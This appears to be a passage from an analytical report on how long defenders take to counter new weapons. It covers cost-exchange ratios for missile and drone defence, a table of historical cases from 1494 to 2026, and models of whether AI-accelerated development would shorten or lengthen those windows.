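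The leaks are a weaker argument than the failures, because the leaks came from trials over enemy territory. Britain halted the GEE trials after its loss, and GEE stayed secret. But trials at home can't reproduce every battlefield condition. The cold of the Russian front and the churned ground of the Somme both exposed important faults.

Whether a combat test is worthwhile depends on how much surprise it uses up. Suppose a large attack has a 50 percent chance of working with an untested weapon and a 90 percent chance with a tested one. The test is then worthwhile if it reduces the gain from a later success by less than 44 percent. Tanks probably met that condition, since they could still surprise the Germans more than a year after their first use. Chlorine did not, because wet cloth began to reduce its effect within two days.

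## Cost-exchange ratios and whether a defence can last

A defence can close a vulnerability window and then fail because its owner runs out of money or interceptors. Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, uses the phrase "window of vulnerability" for the years the United States will need to rebuild its stocks after the 2026 war with Iran. Analysts usually judge whether a defence is affordable by its cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one more attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon costs the attacker. If the ratio is 3, the defender has to add three dollars for every dollar the attacker adds. (Some Cold War writers turned the fraction upside down, so their high numbers favoured the defender.)

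The ratio compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of defending against it. A radar costs the same whether the enemy has 100 missiles or 101, so its price does not count unless the extra missile makes another radar necessary. But one extra missile can force the defender to buy many interceptors. If each interceptor can protect only the city where it stands, and the attacker can aim the extra missile at any of 20 cities, the defender needs another interceptor in all 20. Partly for this reason, American analysts in the 1960s, among them the Air Force general Glenn Kent, concluded that it would always cost the United States more to limit the damage from a Soviet attack than it would cost the Soviet Union to bring the damage back to its earlier level by building more missiles.

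### Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Paul Nitze, his adviser on arms control, set out conditions for deploying them in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. A defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and cost less to expand than the attacking force did. Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) quotes his warning that if the new technologies failed these standards, "we are not about to deploy them".

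Reagan adopted the conditions on survival and cost that May in a secret directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House, 1985). Each condition was meant to answer a common fear about SDI. One fear was that a defence would make a crisis more dangerous, because the Soviet Union would have a reason to strike American defensive satellites first if it could easily destroy them. The directive therefore ruled out a defence that could not survive an attack.

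The other fear was an arms race. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech includes a private comment by Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, that Soviet officials were doing all they could to argue that SDI would force them to build more missiles. They would have little reason to build more if each new missile cost them more than it cost the United States to stop it. This is a stricter standard than whether the United States could afford the defence. With its larger economy, the United States could have afforded a ratio somewhat above 1, spending more to stop each missile than the Soviet Union spent to add it, but the Soviet Union would still have gained by adding missiles.

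Défense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the cost condition because the first stage of any system has large fixed costs. Tobey and Steiner, who were on the National Security Council staff, wrote in *SDI Briefing*, an early 1987 memorandum, that he had a limited but legitimate point. Weinberger's department was proposing 210 satellites with ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 ground-based interceptors, for $32 billion to $60 billion. That averages $10 million to $19 million per interceptor, but an additional one would have cost less because the sensors would already have been in place.

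Tobey and Steiner had more serious doubts about whether the satellites would survive. In its half-page answer to their question on this, the Pentagon did not consider whether the Soviet Union could open a gap in the defence by aiming ballistic missiles at the satellites.

Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said Nitze had introduced the conditions to kill SDI. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, contrasts this with the view of General William Burns, who had worked for Nitze and thought the conditions were meant to stop only a premature deployment. The 1987 memorandum supports Burns's view. Tobey and Steiner wanted to keep the conditions because these had protected SDI from the charge that it was destabilising, and thought dropping the cost condition would badly damage the programme.

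Nitze's reasoning also assumes that Soviet planners compared prices. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) dispute that Soviet building was mainly a reaction to American programmes. They cite a 1995 Pentagon study which found that the Soviet Union responded to improvements in American technology, but that the number of weapons it built depended mostly on its arms industry's need for steady work. If that is right, a cheap American defence might not have slowed Soviet production, although it would still have let the United States keep up at a lower cost.

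### When a shot is worth firing

Suppose an interceptor destroys its target with probability p. If misses are independent, the probability that n interceptors fired at the same target all miss, called the leakage, is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.8, the leakage is 20 percent with one interceptor and 4 percent with two.

Suppose each interceptor costs $1 million and the attacker sends a $50,000 drone. Firing two interceptors gives a cost ratio of 40 to 1 against the defender. But firing is still worthwhile if the drone would otherwise destroy something worth $10 million, because the two interceptors cost $2 million and reduce the expected loss by $9.6 million, to $400,000.

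| Interceptors fired | Leakage | Total cost | Expected loss avoided | Loss avoided by the last interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 4% | $2 million | $9.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $3 million | $9.92 million | $0.32 million |

A third interceptor would cost more than it saves. Decoys further reduce the number of interceptors worth firing. If 40 percent of the drones were unarmed, about the share estimated for Russia's attacks in October 2025, and the defenders could not tell which ones were armed, the second interceptor would avoid an expected loss of only $960,000, less than the cost of firing it.

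A defender with enough time can fire one interceptor, see whether it hits, and fire the second only after a miss. The leakage is still 4 percent, but the defender uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of two, and the ratio falls from 40 to 24. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* assumes that American forces fired this way against Iran in 2026. According to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology*, defenders used 361 interceptors against 339 Iranian missiles in June 2025, or about 1.1 per missile. But American crews in Qatar fired 30 interceptors at 13 missiles during that war, although Iran had warned them of the attack.

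The formula underestimates leakage when interceptors share a weakness. Suppose that 5 percent of attacking weapons have a feature that defeats every interceptor, and that each interceptor's overall chance of a hit is still 0.8. Firing two interceptors at each weapon then lets through about 7 percent of weapons instead of 4, and firing more cannot bring leakage below 5 percent.

This arithmetic shows only whether one shot is worth firing. That is separate from whether the defender's stocks will outlast the attack, and from whether the defender could afford to go on for years while the attacker built more weapons, so a defence can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

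### Prices from Iron Dome to Iran

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is a well-known case of an unfavourable cost-exchange ratio. Widely quoted estimates put its interceptor at around $50,000 and a home-made rocket from Gaza at no more than $1,000. But Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. If only one rocket in three threatens a built-up area, an attacker paying $1,000 per rocket spends $3,000 for each interceptor fired, and the ratio falls from 50 to about 17.

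In the Red Sea, a US Navy SM-2 missile costs up to 50 times as much as the $50,000 drone it is fired at, and Popular Information reports an average of two interceptors fired at each Houthi missile in 2024 and 2025. But a modern destroyer costs about $2 billion, so two SM-2s are worth firing if they reduce the chance of losing the ship by even 0.25 percentage points, before counting the lives of its crew.

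Ukraine's interceptor drones shift the cost advantage to the defender. They typically cost a few thousand dollars each, while most estimates for a propeller-driven Shahed are between $20,000 and $50,000. If Ukraine uses three $3,000 interceptors to stop a $35,000 Shahed, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is about 0.26. This excludes the cost of radars and trained crews, and Ukraine must add more of both once attacks exceed what the existing ones can handle. Interceptors fast enough to catch jet-powered drones will probably also cost more.

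Each shot cost far more in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites an August news report that American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors. THAAD has a longer range and reaches higher altitudes than Patriot. The report also cites a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that replacing the interceptors fired up to 1 August would cost $13.1 billion. Together these figures imply a rough average of $6.4 million per interceptor, though they come from different sources.

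If defenders used between 1.1 and 2.3 interceptors per missile, as they had in June 2025, they spent roughly $7 million to $15 million to stop each missile. Iran does not publish what its missiles cost, but most probably cost less than that.

### Stocks in the war with Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that the American-led coalition had intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 drones by mid-May 2026. The New Arab's *US missile defences may take years to rebuild after Iran war* reports an estimate by RUSI, a British think tank, that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states used almost 4,200 defensive munitions in the first 16 days of the war, or about 260 a day. Several kinds of interceptor were close to running out by late March.

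The table combines CSIS estimates with the August news report. The figures for the period up to the April ceasefire come from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The July stock figures come from Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

| American interceptor | Stock before the war | Used by the April ceasefire | Reported used by August | Estimated stock in July |
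|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | about 1,700 | under 1,000 |
| THAAD | about 360 | 190–290 | about 200 | about 250 |

The Patriot figures are consistent, and KTVZ, an American television station, reported that the CSIS estimates from April closely matched classified Pentagon data. The THAAD figures conflict, because if the United States began with 360 and used 200, it should have had 160 left in July, not 250. New deliveries cannot explain the difference. According to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, there had been none since August 2023, and the next was expected by April 2027.

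During the main campaign of 39 days, American forces fired 27 to 37 Patriots a day. According to the South Korean article *Missiles Short Despite $100 Billion in Orders* (Jeong, 2026), Lockheed Martin built 620 of the newest type in 2025, or 1.7 a day. American forces were using Patriots 16 to 22 times as fast as the company built them. Even if the United States kept all 620 a year, replacing the 1,700 it had fired by August would take almost three years. Foreign buyers have orders too, and the US Army expected only 172 new Patriots in the 2026 fiscal year.

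More money will not solve this problem quickly. The Pentagon has signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for the newest Patriot missiles and plans to raise production to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. But few companies make the rocket motors or the seekers, which find and follow the target, and new suppliers have to pass military quality tests. Jeong reports that most of the extra missiles should arrive after 2028. The CBO expects replacing certain interceptors to take at least five years, even with higher production.

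The Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", while President Donald Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could ever think of using. For interceptors, the evidence fits the inspector general's account much better. Trump's claim could be true of munitions as a whole, since the United States has plenty of cheap bombs. The interceptor shortage also extends beyond the Middle East, because American forces in the western Pacific rely on the same types.

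### Making a limited stock last

When a defender cannot replace its interceptors in time, the price of an interceptor no longer measures what the defender gives up by firing it. Suppose a $1 million interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile that is certain to be fired later at a $50 million power station, and no other interceptor is available. Keeping it for that attack is worth up to $40 million to the defender, so firing it now to protect the $10 million target in the earlier example would be a mistake.

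A shortage also changes how many interceptors to fire at each incoming missile. Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and expects 1,000 missiles aimed at equally valuable targets. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, about 200 missiles get through. If it fires two at each of the first 500, about 20 of those get through, but so do all of the other 500 because it has no interceptors left. Park warned in July that low stocks might force American and allied crews to take more risks of this kind.

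The attacker can run out too, and the defender can speed this up by destroying launchers. If an attacker fires 100 missiles a day and the defender uses two interceptors on each, a stock of 2,000 interceptors lasts ten days. If air strikes cut daily launches by 10 percent every day, the attacker fires at most 1,000 missiles in total, and the same stock is enough for the whole war.

Something like this happened in 2026. CSIS reports that Iranian launches had fallen significantly by the end of the first week, which reduced the need for interceptors. By then American aircraft had suppressed much of Iran's air defence and could use guided bombs that cost about $100,000 each instead of $2.6 million cruise missiles. One such bomb dropped on a loaded launcher could save several million dollars' worth of interceptors. Iran may have been saving some missiles for later, so the decline in launches does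 not show how many launchers the bombing destroyed.

### Wealth and a long competition

Critics of the cost-exchange ratio point out that it leaves out each side's wealth. Replacing the interceptors would cost $13.1 billion, little more than 1 percent of an annual US defence budget of about $1 trillion. That is about a third of the $38 billion that the CBO estimates the war has cost (Oliverio, 2026, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*). The United States can therefore afford a ratio that a poorer country could not, at least against an opponent with an economy the size of Iran's.

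Ukraine is poorer than its attacker and does not have that choice. Russia launched more than 53,000 long-range drones in 2025. If Ukraine had fired two $1 million interceptors at each, it would have spent over $106 billion, roughly half its annual economic output. Sending three $3,000 interceptor drones at each would have cost about $480 million. The cheaper defence stops fewer of the fastest drones, but it is the only one Ukraine could pay for every year.

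Even the United States would struggle with a high enough ratio against a rival of similar wealth. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports a CBO estimate for Golden Dome, the national missile defence the Trump administration is planning. The 7,800 interceptors in orbit would cost $743 billion over 20 years, or about $95 million each. Satellites in low orbit circle the earth, so only a small share are near any one launch site at a given moment. If that share were 2 percent and an enemy could launch one more missile from the same place at the same time, the United States would need 50 more interceptors, which would cost almost $4.8 billion at the average price.

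Additional interceptors might be much cheaper than the average, as Weinberger argued about SDI. But to match the cost of a $100 million missile, each of the 50 interceptors needed to counter it would have to cost no more than $2 million. Such a defence could still be worth having against a country with only a few missiles. It would fail Nitze's test against Russia or China, either of which could afford to add more.

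### Virtual attrition

The ratio also leaves out virtual attrition, the effort an opponent diverts to protecting itself. Stillion and Clark found that forcing an opponent to delay its operations or spend heavily on defence is often cheaper than destroying a large share of its forces.

In 1944 the British had up to a fifth of their bomber force jamming German radar and radio instead of dropping bombs. A force that loses 1 percent of its aircraft on every mission and receives no replacements drops about 13 percent fewer bombs over 30 missions than it would without losses. Diverting 20 percent of the force from the start reduces the total by 20 percent, even if no aircraft are lost. Comparing the price of the German air defences only with the price of the bombers they shot down would therefore leave out the benefit of diverting bombers to jamming.

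Virtual attrition depends on the opponent's beliefs as well as on equipment, and it is hard to price. The British diverted those bombers because they believed that losses would otherwise be much higher, so the Germans had to keep shooting aircraft down for the effect to last. Attackers can also impose virtual attrition. Submarines made the Allies sail in convoy, and the delays cut the carrying capacity of some American coastal ships, including ships that never met a submarine, by almost a third.

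## What made some windows short and others long

Some defenders countered a new weapon within a month, while others took decades. The table gives the dates for all eight cases, with separate rows where a case involved more than one weapon or defender. A dagger (†) marks a date that historians dispute or that depends on what counts as effective.

| Case | First effective use | First countermeasure | Effective defence | Length of window | Longest stage |
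|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege guns, Italy | October 1494† | Earthworks at Pisa, 1500 | About 1530† | About 36 years (15 to 115) | Produce |
| Gas: chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloth, 24 April 1915 | 6 July 1915† | 75 days (28 to 75) | Produce |
| Gas: phosgene | 19 December 1915 | P helmet, autumn 1915 | January 1917† | About 13 months, or none | Produce |
| Gas: mustard | 12 July 1917 | Box respirator, already in use | None by the armistice | At least 487 days | Unfinished |
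| Submarines: Britain, 1917 | 1 February 1917† | Coal convoys, 7 February 1917 | October 1917† | About 8 months (8 to 17) | Deploy |
| Submarines: American coast | January 1942 | Convoys, May 1942 | May 1942 | About 4 months | Decision, or lack of escorts† |
| Submarines: wolf packs | Autumn 1940 | Direction finders on ships, 1941 | May 1943 | About 2½ years | Produce |
| Bombers: by day | 10 July 1940† | Radar and fighters, already in use | Already in place | None (23 years from the 1917 raids) | Finished beforehand |
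| Bombers: by night | 7 September 1940 | Guns and fighters, already in use | None by May 1941 | At least 246 days | Unfinished |
| Radio: Knickebein | 28 August 1940 | Jammers, 20 August 1940 | Mid-November 1940 | 80 days | Produce and deploy |
| Radio: X-Gerät | 14 November 1940 | November or December 1940† | January 1941, or never† | 2 months to over 6 | Unclear |
| Radio: GEE | 8 March 1942 | Jamming, 4 August 1942 | 1 December 1942 | 268 days | Produce and deploy |
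| Radar: H2S | 30 January 1943 | Homing receivers, September 1943 | No known date | At least 7 months | Design and produce |
| Radar: Window | 24 July 1943 | *Wilde Sau*, within 9 days | 23 August 1943 | 30 days | Deploy and train |
| Missiles: V-1 | 15 June 1944 | Fighters and guns, already in use | About 28 August 1944 | 74 days | Deploy and train |
| Missiles: V-2 | 8 September 1944† | None in flight | None by March 1945 | At least 200 days | Design |
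| Ships: radio-guided bombs | 27 August 1943 | Jamming, 26 November 1943 | Spring 1944 | 7 to 8 months | Unclear |
| Ships: Styx against Israel | 21 October 1967 | Jammers and chaff, by 1973 | By 6 October 1973 | At most 6 years | Probably design |
| Ships: Styx against larger navies | 21 October 1967 | No clear date | During the 1980s† | 13 years or more | Design and produce |
| Drones: FPV | Early 2023 | Small jammers, 2023 | None by December 2026 | Nearly 4 years so far | Produce |
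| Drones: propeller-driven Shahed | September 2022 | Missiles, already in use | About May 2026† | About 44 months | Produce |
| Drones: jet Shahed | Late July 2025 | Interceptor drone, November 2025 | None by November 2026 | At least 16 months | Produce |

In 12 of the 22 rows, the defender spent longest on producing its defence, or on deploying it and training people to use it. But the rows differ in too many ways for the table alone to explain why some windows were longer than others. Pairs of cases that are alike in most ways are better evidence.

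### Three pairs

Germany began firing the V-1 and the V-2 at London within three months of each other, each with a warhead of about a ton. The same commanders defended the city against both and had warning of both. They closed the V-1's window in 74 days, but after 200 days they still had no way to stop a V-2. The comparison is imperfect because the V-2 was also easier to launch from a hidden site, but the main difference was that it fell too fast for guns or fighters to stop. This is strong evidence that the physical difficulty of stopping a weapon can outweigh everything a defender does.

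Knickebein and H2S both helped bombers find targets at night, and in each case the defender captured the equipment early. Britain needed only about two months to field its first jammers, because Knickebein worked at about 30 megahertz, a frequency that ordinary equipment could produce. H2S worked at about 3,000 megahertz, and German factories could not make powerful transmitters for frequencies much above 500. Stillion and Clark report that Wolfgang Martini, the head of the German air force's signals service, assembled the best radar experts from industry and universities only about three weeks after the first capture. The Germans still needed another two years to field a radar in the same band.

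Britain also had a year's warning of Knickebein, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing GEE with H2S provides a check, because Germany was the defender against both. German engineers jammed GEE about ten weeks after they understood it, using technology they already had, but they took more than five months to field even a receiver against H2S.

A known remedy saves design time but does not guarantee a quick decision. Britain in 1917 and the United States in 1942 could both have used an old remedy, the convoy, from the start, yet Britain's window lasted about eight months and the American one about four. Both navies were short of escorts, and senior officers in both thought a weakly escorted convoy was worse than none. Britain spent 85 days deciding, about a third of its window. The Americans also waited, although they had Britain's experience to learn from and were already escorting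 convoys across the Atlantic. The usual sum of five stages (detect, understand, design, produce, and deploy and train) leaves out the time spent deciding, so it needs a sixth term, t(decide).

### Warning, captured equipment and industry

Excluding X-Gerät, whose dates are too uncertain, the four shortest windows lasted between 30 and 80 days and were for Window, the V-1, chlorine and Knickebein. In three of these cases the defender had begun work before the weapon's first large-scale use. Hajo Herrmann was already training the night fighters he would use against Window, American engineers had developed the proximity fuze used against the V-1, and Britain had its first jammers to use against Knickebein. Work on a defence against chlorine had not begun beforehand, but a flannel bag soaked in cheap chemicals could stop the gas.

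Advance warning was therefore valuable when defenders used it to start work early, but often they did not. A Venetian ambassador described the new French guns 28 months before they reached Italy, and Ukraine had a year's notice of jet drones before they began to overwhelm its interceptors. Britain did act on its warning of the V-2, but it could not have produced an interceptor for it in 1944, however much it prepared.

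Capturing a weapon mainly helps defenders understand it, which was seldom the slowest stage of countering it. German technicians had an H2S set three days after its first use, while Israel's engineers defeated the Styx without ever examining one. Even so, captures probably explain part of why countermeasures came faster in the air than at sea. Stillion and Clark attribute the difference to aircraft crashing on enemy territory, where the defender can examine the equipment and question the crew.

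The radio direction finders on Allied ships fit this argument. German engineers had struggled to make such equipment practical on a submarine and wrongly assumed that the Allies could not install it on ships either. The U-boats had no technical answer until 1944. Codebreaking can stay hidden for even longer, because the victim sees no weapon. The Germans read British convoy codes for three years, starting in late 1940.

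A country's total industrial strength is a poor predictor of a short window, even though production so often took longest. Brow uses an index based on each country's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, and total and urban population. In 1940 Germany scored 0.171 and Britain 0.094, yet Britain had the better air defence. A defender needs the capacity to make a particular thing, such as a magnetron or a fast interceptor drone, and a large steel industry may not help with that.

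Good organisation made the most difference when the defence was a new way of using existing equipment. British commanders moved London's guns to the coast in less than four days, and German night fighters changed their tactics within a month of the first use of Window. But organisation could not make up for missing equipment, as Britain found when German bombers began attacking at night.

### The pressure of continuous attack

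Norsk Luftvern is wrong to claim as a general rule that air defenders throughout the past century have answered new threats five to ten years after first seeing them in combat. The article attributes this delay to the time governments take to approve a requirement, find the money and develop the equipment. In the table, only Israel's defence against the Styx, at up to six years, could fall within the five-to-ten-year range. Some of the article's own examples do not fit either. It dates the threat from nuclear-armed bombers to about 1949 and the American Nike Ajax anti-aircraft missile to 1953, a gap of four years.

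A lack of urgency explains long delays better in countries at peace. After Styx missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, nobody was firing such missiles at American warships, and the US Navy took about 13 years to install its first automatic gun for shooting them down. Israel, whose neighbours had the missile, needed less than half that time to field a counter. When V-1s were falling on London every day, Air Marshal Roderic Hill could order anti-aircraft guns moved to the coast, a decision that peacetime officials might have debated for months.

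Continuous attack does not guarantee a short window. Ukraine has faced long-range drones since September 2022 and took about 44 months to contain the propeller-driven model, while Russia kept modifying it and launching more. Continuous attack also seems to shorten windows more than it does, because a window that opens and closes during a four-year war cannot last longer than four years, while one that spans a long peace can.

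### What other studies measured

To measure how long a technological advantage lasts, Brow compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials greatly reduce their radar echo. For each he examined the political context, the country's resources (scientific, industrial and other), how well it kept its secrets, and how fully it integrated the technology into its forces and strategy. He concluded that Britain's advantage in radar lasted about nine months, the American atomic monopoly less than five years, and the advantage in stealth almost twenty.

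These figures show how long one country stayed ahead of another, which may have little to do with how long a defence took. The atomic monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected it to last at least twenty years, but spies helped the Soviet scientists catch up. A second country's bomb can deter an attack but cannot stop one, so the vulnerability window for atomic weapons, which opened in August 1945, is still open after 81 years.

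Radar is a different problem because it was the defence, so its nine-month window is how long a defender stayed ahead of an attacker. Brow equates this period with the Battle of Britain, but by Dowding's dates that battle lasted less than four months.

Brow dates the stealth window from the mid-1980s, when the American F-117 was still secret, to 2002, when an American think tank published its first papers on how opponents might keep American forces out of a region. Neither date marks a use in combat or a working defence. The F-117 first went into action over Panama in 1989, against almost no air defences. Its first effective use was over Iraq in 1991, when F-117s flew 2 percent of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets. Serbian forces shot one down in March 1999, eight years after that, but this was a first countermeasure at most, since the Americans had been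 flying the same routes for days.

Brow considers integration and an unstable political context the most important of his four variables, but three cases are too few to support that ranking. He places industry and resources lower partly because he assumes any country able to compete already has them, so his cases could hardly show what happens when a country lacks them.

*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, measured how long armies took to master their own weapons. It examined 18 advances, from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb, and distinguished a weapon's invention, its adoption by an armed force, and its assimilation, when tactics and organisation make full use of it. Adoption usually came 15 to 20 years after invention. Armies had old stocks to use up and senior officers attached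 to the weapons of their youth, and long periods of peace gave them few chances to test new weapons. For example, a French officer commissioned at 21 in 1872 would not have faced a European enemy until he was 63.

Assimilation took about another twenty years, which had changed little over the previous century. One sign that an army had assimilated a weapon was that it could cope with the enemy's countermeasures. The twenty years can therefore end with the attacker getting the better of the defence, which is almost the opposite of a window closing. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, for example, considered the tank fully assimilated by the German campaigns of 1939 and 1940, more than twenty years after Flers. But German soldiers had dug trenches too wide for it within 14 months of that battle.

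### How far the cases can be trusted

Twelve of the 22 rows come from the Second World War, and in most of those Britain and Germany were fighting each other. These wartime rows share many of the same scientists, factories and commanders, so the 22 rows are weaker evidence than 22 independent cases would be.

The cases in this report are also famous ones. Historians write about weapons that caused alarm, and a device that the defender countered at once may leave little trace in the records. Y-Gerät, the third German bombing aid, probably opened no window and might be forgotten if Knickebein and X-Gerät had not come before it. Leaving out such cases would make windows look longer than they usually are.

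Leaving out windows with no known closing date biases the median in the other direction, toward shorter windows. The table has six of these, and the median for the other 16 is about eight months. If all six lasted more than 30 months, the median for the whole table would be nearly two years.

Often the fighting stopped before the defence was ready, as happened with mustard gas and the V-2. German night bombing of Britain stopped in 1941 and resumed in strength in the winter of 1943–44. Stillion and Clark describe Britain's night defences as highly effective by then, so that window closed at some point in the intervening two and a half years. They also describe the Cold War contest between American listening equipment and ever quieter Soviet submarines, which the Soviet collapse suspended for about twenty years.

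### Have windows become shorter?

Italian cities took about 36 years to counter siege guns, far longer than most defenders in the table, mostly because rebuilding city walls was expensive. But this is the only case from before 1915, and the windows since then show no clear trend. Chlorine's window lasted 75 days in 1915, the V-1's 74 days in 1944, and the propeller-driven Shahed's about 44 months from 2022.

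Some defences may now take longer to develop. Alach notes in *Slowing Military Change* (2008) that the American P-51 fighter of the Second World War went from requirement to service in two years, whereas the F-22 took 24, from 1981 to 2005. Wartime urgency explains only part of the difference, because the American P-26 fighter also took just two years in the early 1930s, and the F-104 took four in the 1950s. Alach found less of a slowdown in electronics, and many defences depend more on a new radio or computer program than on a new aircraft. Slow weapon development can also help defenders by giving them more years to notice what is coming.

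Within a single war, first countermeasures sometimes arrived faster as the fighting went on, as Stillion and Clark found for the night bombing war. Codebreaking did not follow this pattern. The Allies first read the U-boats' Enigma messages in May 1941, lost the ability early in 1942 when the Germans improved the cipher, and did not regain it until that December.

After a war ended, armed forces also lost much of what they had learned. Britain had dismantled London's air defences by 1920, and the US Navy had no convoys on its own coast when it entered the Second World War in 1941. Armed forces neglected electronic warfare in the same way after 1945. During the Korean War, Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters forced American B-29 bombers to fly at night, as British and German bombers had done ten years earlier. North Korea and China then built up their night defences with radars, searchlights and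 guns. By mid-1952, two years into the war, the Americans were refurbishing jammers from the Second World War, which worked well enough because the radars were just as old.

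## Whether AI-speed development would shorten or lengthen the windows

In just over half of the historical windows, the slowest stage was either production or deployment and training. AI can already find software flaws and weaknesses in codes much faster than people can, but it speeds up factories and training less directly. Attackers can use AI too. Whether windows become shorter or longer therefore depends on which stages AI speeds up and how many new attacks arrive in the meantime.

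### The five stages at ten times the speed

Suppose a defender needs 24 months to counter a new weapon: 1 month to detect it, 1 to understand it, 4 to design a defence, 12 to produce it, and 6 to deploy it and train people. If AI makes design ten times as fast, that stage takes 0.4 months and the window lasts 20.4 months, only 15 percent less. Even if the first three stages took no time at all, the window would last 18 months.

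A software-only defence needs no factory, because copying it costs almost nothing. The table is based on the assumptions that manual installation still takes six months to reach everyone and that automatic updates take almost no time.

| Stages that become ten times as fast | Physical defence | Software installed by hand | Software installed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
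| Design | 20.4 months | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Detect, understand and design | 18.6 months | 6.6 months | 0.6 months |
| All five | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |

Suppose AI also lets attackers introduce a new attack every 2.4 months instead of every 24. Eight more attacks would arrive before the physical defence against the first was in place. The average number of windows open at once is the length of each window divided by the interval between attacks. At the old pace, that was 24/24, or one. With faster design on both sides, it would be 20.4/2.4, or 8.5, even though each window is shorter. A defender using automatic updates, with AI speeding up the first three stages, would be exposed for only 0.6 months in every 2.4. That is a quarter of the time, the same share as before either side had AI.

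The windows could also become longer if the defences have to share a factory. If the factory can make only one kind of defence at a time and needs a year for each, while five new attacks arrive every year, the defence against the tenth attack would be ready almost nine years after that attack began.

This example probably overstates the attackers' advantage, because they need factories too. Ten times as many missile designs would not put ten times as many kinds of missile into service. One defence can also work against several attacks, as the proximity fuze did. But attackers can often get past a defence with a small change, such as switching a drone's radio frequency, and the defender then has to distribute a countermeasure along a whole front.

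AI might not shorten the understanding stage either, if an attack uses science the defender does not know. German technicians understood the captured H2S radar within two months because they already knew how radar worked. A defender whose AI was much weaker than the attacker's might not recognise what it had captured.

### When more effort helps the defender

AI in effect gives both sides more researchers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' effort by the same proportion helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

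Their model of software concerns zero-days, flaws that the software's makers and users do not know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N. If there are ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and zero when each finds all ten.

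An invasion works in much the same way. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one division, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one division, the defender must spread it across all ten points, while the attacker can concentrate at one and get most of a division through. If each side has five, the defender can put half a division at every point and hold the line. Adding forces to both sides therefore helps the attacker until the defender has enough to fill the gaps in its line, after which it helps the defender.

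Missile defence is different because some interceptors miss, and the defender can hardly fill the sky with them. If 4 percent of missiles get through when two interceptors are fired at each, as in the earlier example, four missiles in an attack of 100 reach their targets, and 40 in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growth in missile forces probably always favours the attacker. They are far from certain, but think defensive drones might eventually fill the airspace around a target, since drones can hover and coordinate with one another.

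They could not say whether automated searches for software flaws would favour attackers or defenders in the short run. More searching could help attackers at first, but attackers and defenders with similar tools would tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run they expected defenders to gain, provided defenders could find most flaws in their software faster than programmers introduced new ones.

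The model doesn't include time, so a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. This leaves out the slowest part of the defender's work, which is fixing the flaw. The table compares a defender that fixes every flaw it finds with one that fixes only a quarter of them before the attack.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes a quarter |
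|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

In the right-hand column, more searching never starts to help the defender. Under the same formula, more searching eventually helps only if the defender fixes more than half of what it finds.

### Layers of defence and relative speed

Companies seldom rely on one defence. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled a target protected by several layers, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for intruders. If each layer fails with probability p, an attempt gets through all n layers with probability p^n. The probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is then:

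L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If a defense has ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through at least once. Defenders would need only three more layers to keep that risk from rising if the attacker made ten times as many attempts, and 17 more if the attacker made a million times as many. Using AI to launch huge numbers of varied attacks could therefore help an attacker less than the number of attacks suggests.

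Speed matters more in Lohn's second version, where every layer eventually gives way but delays the attacker, which gives the defender time to notice. If an attacker needs time τ to get past each layer and the defender detects intruders at rate λ, the chance of getting through n layers undetected is e^(−λτn). If both sides become ten times as fast, λτ does not change, so each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker has time for more attempts.

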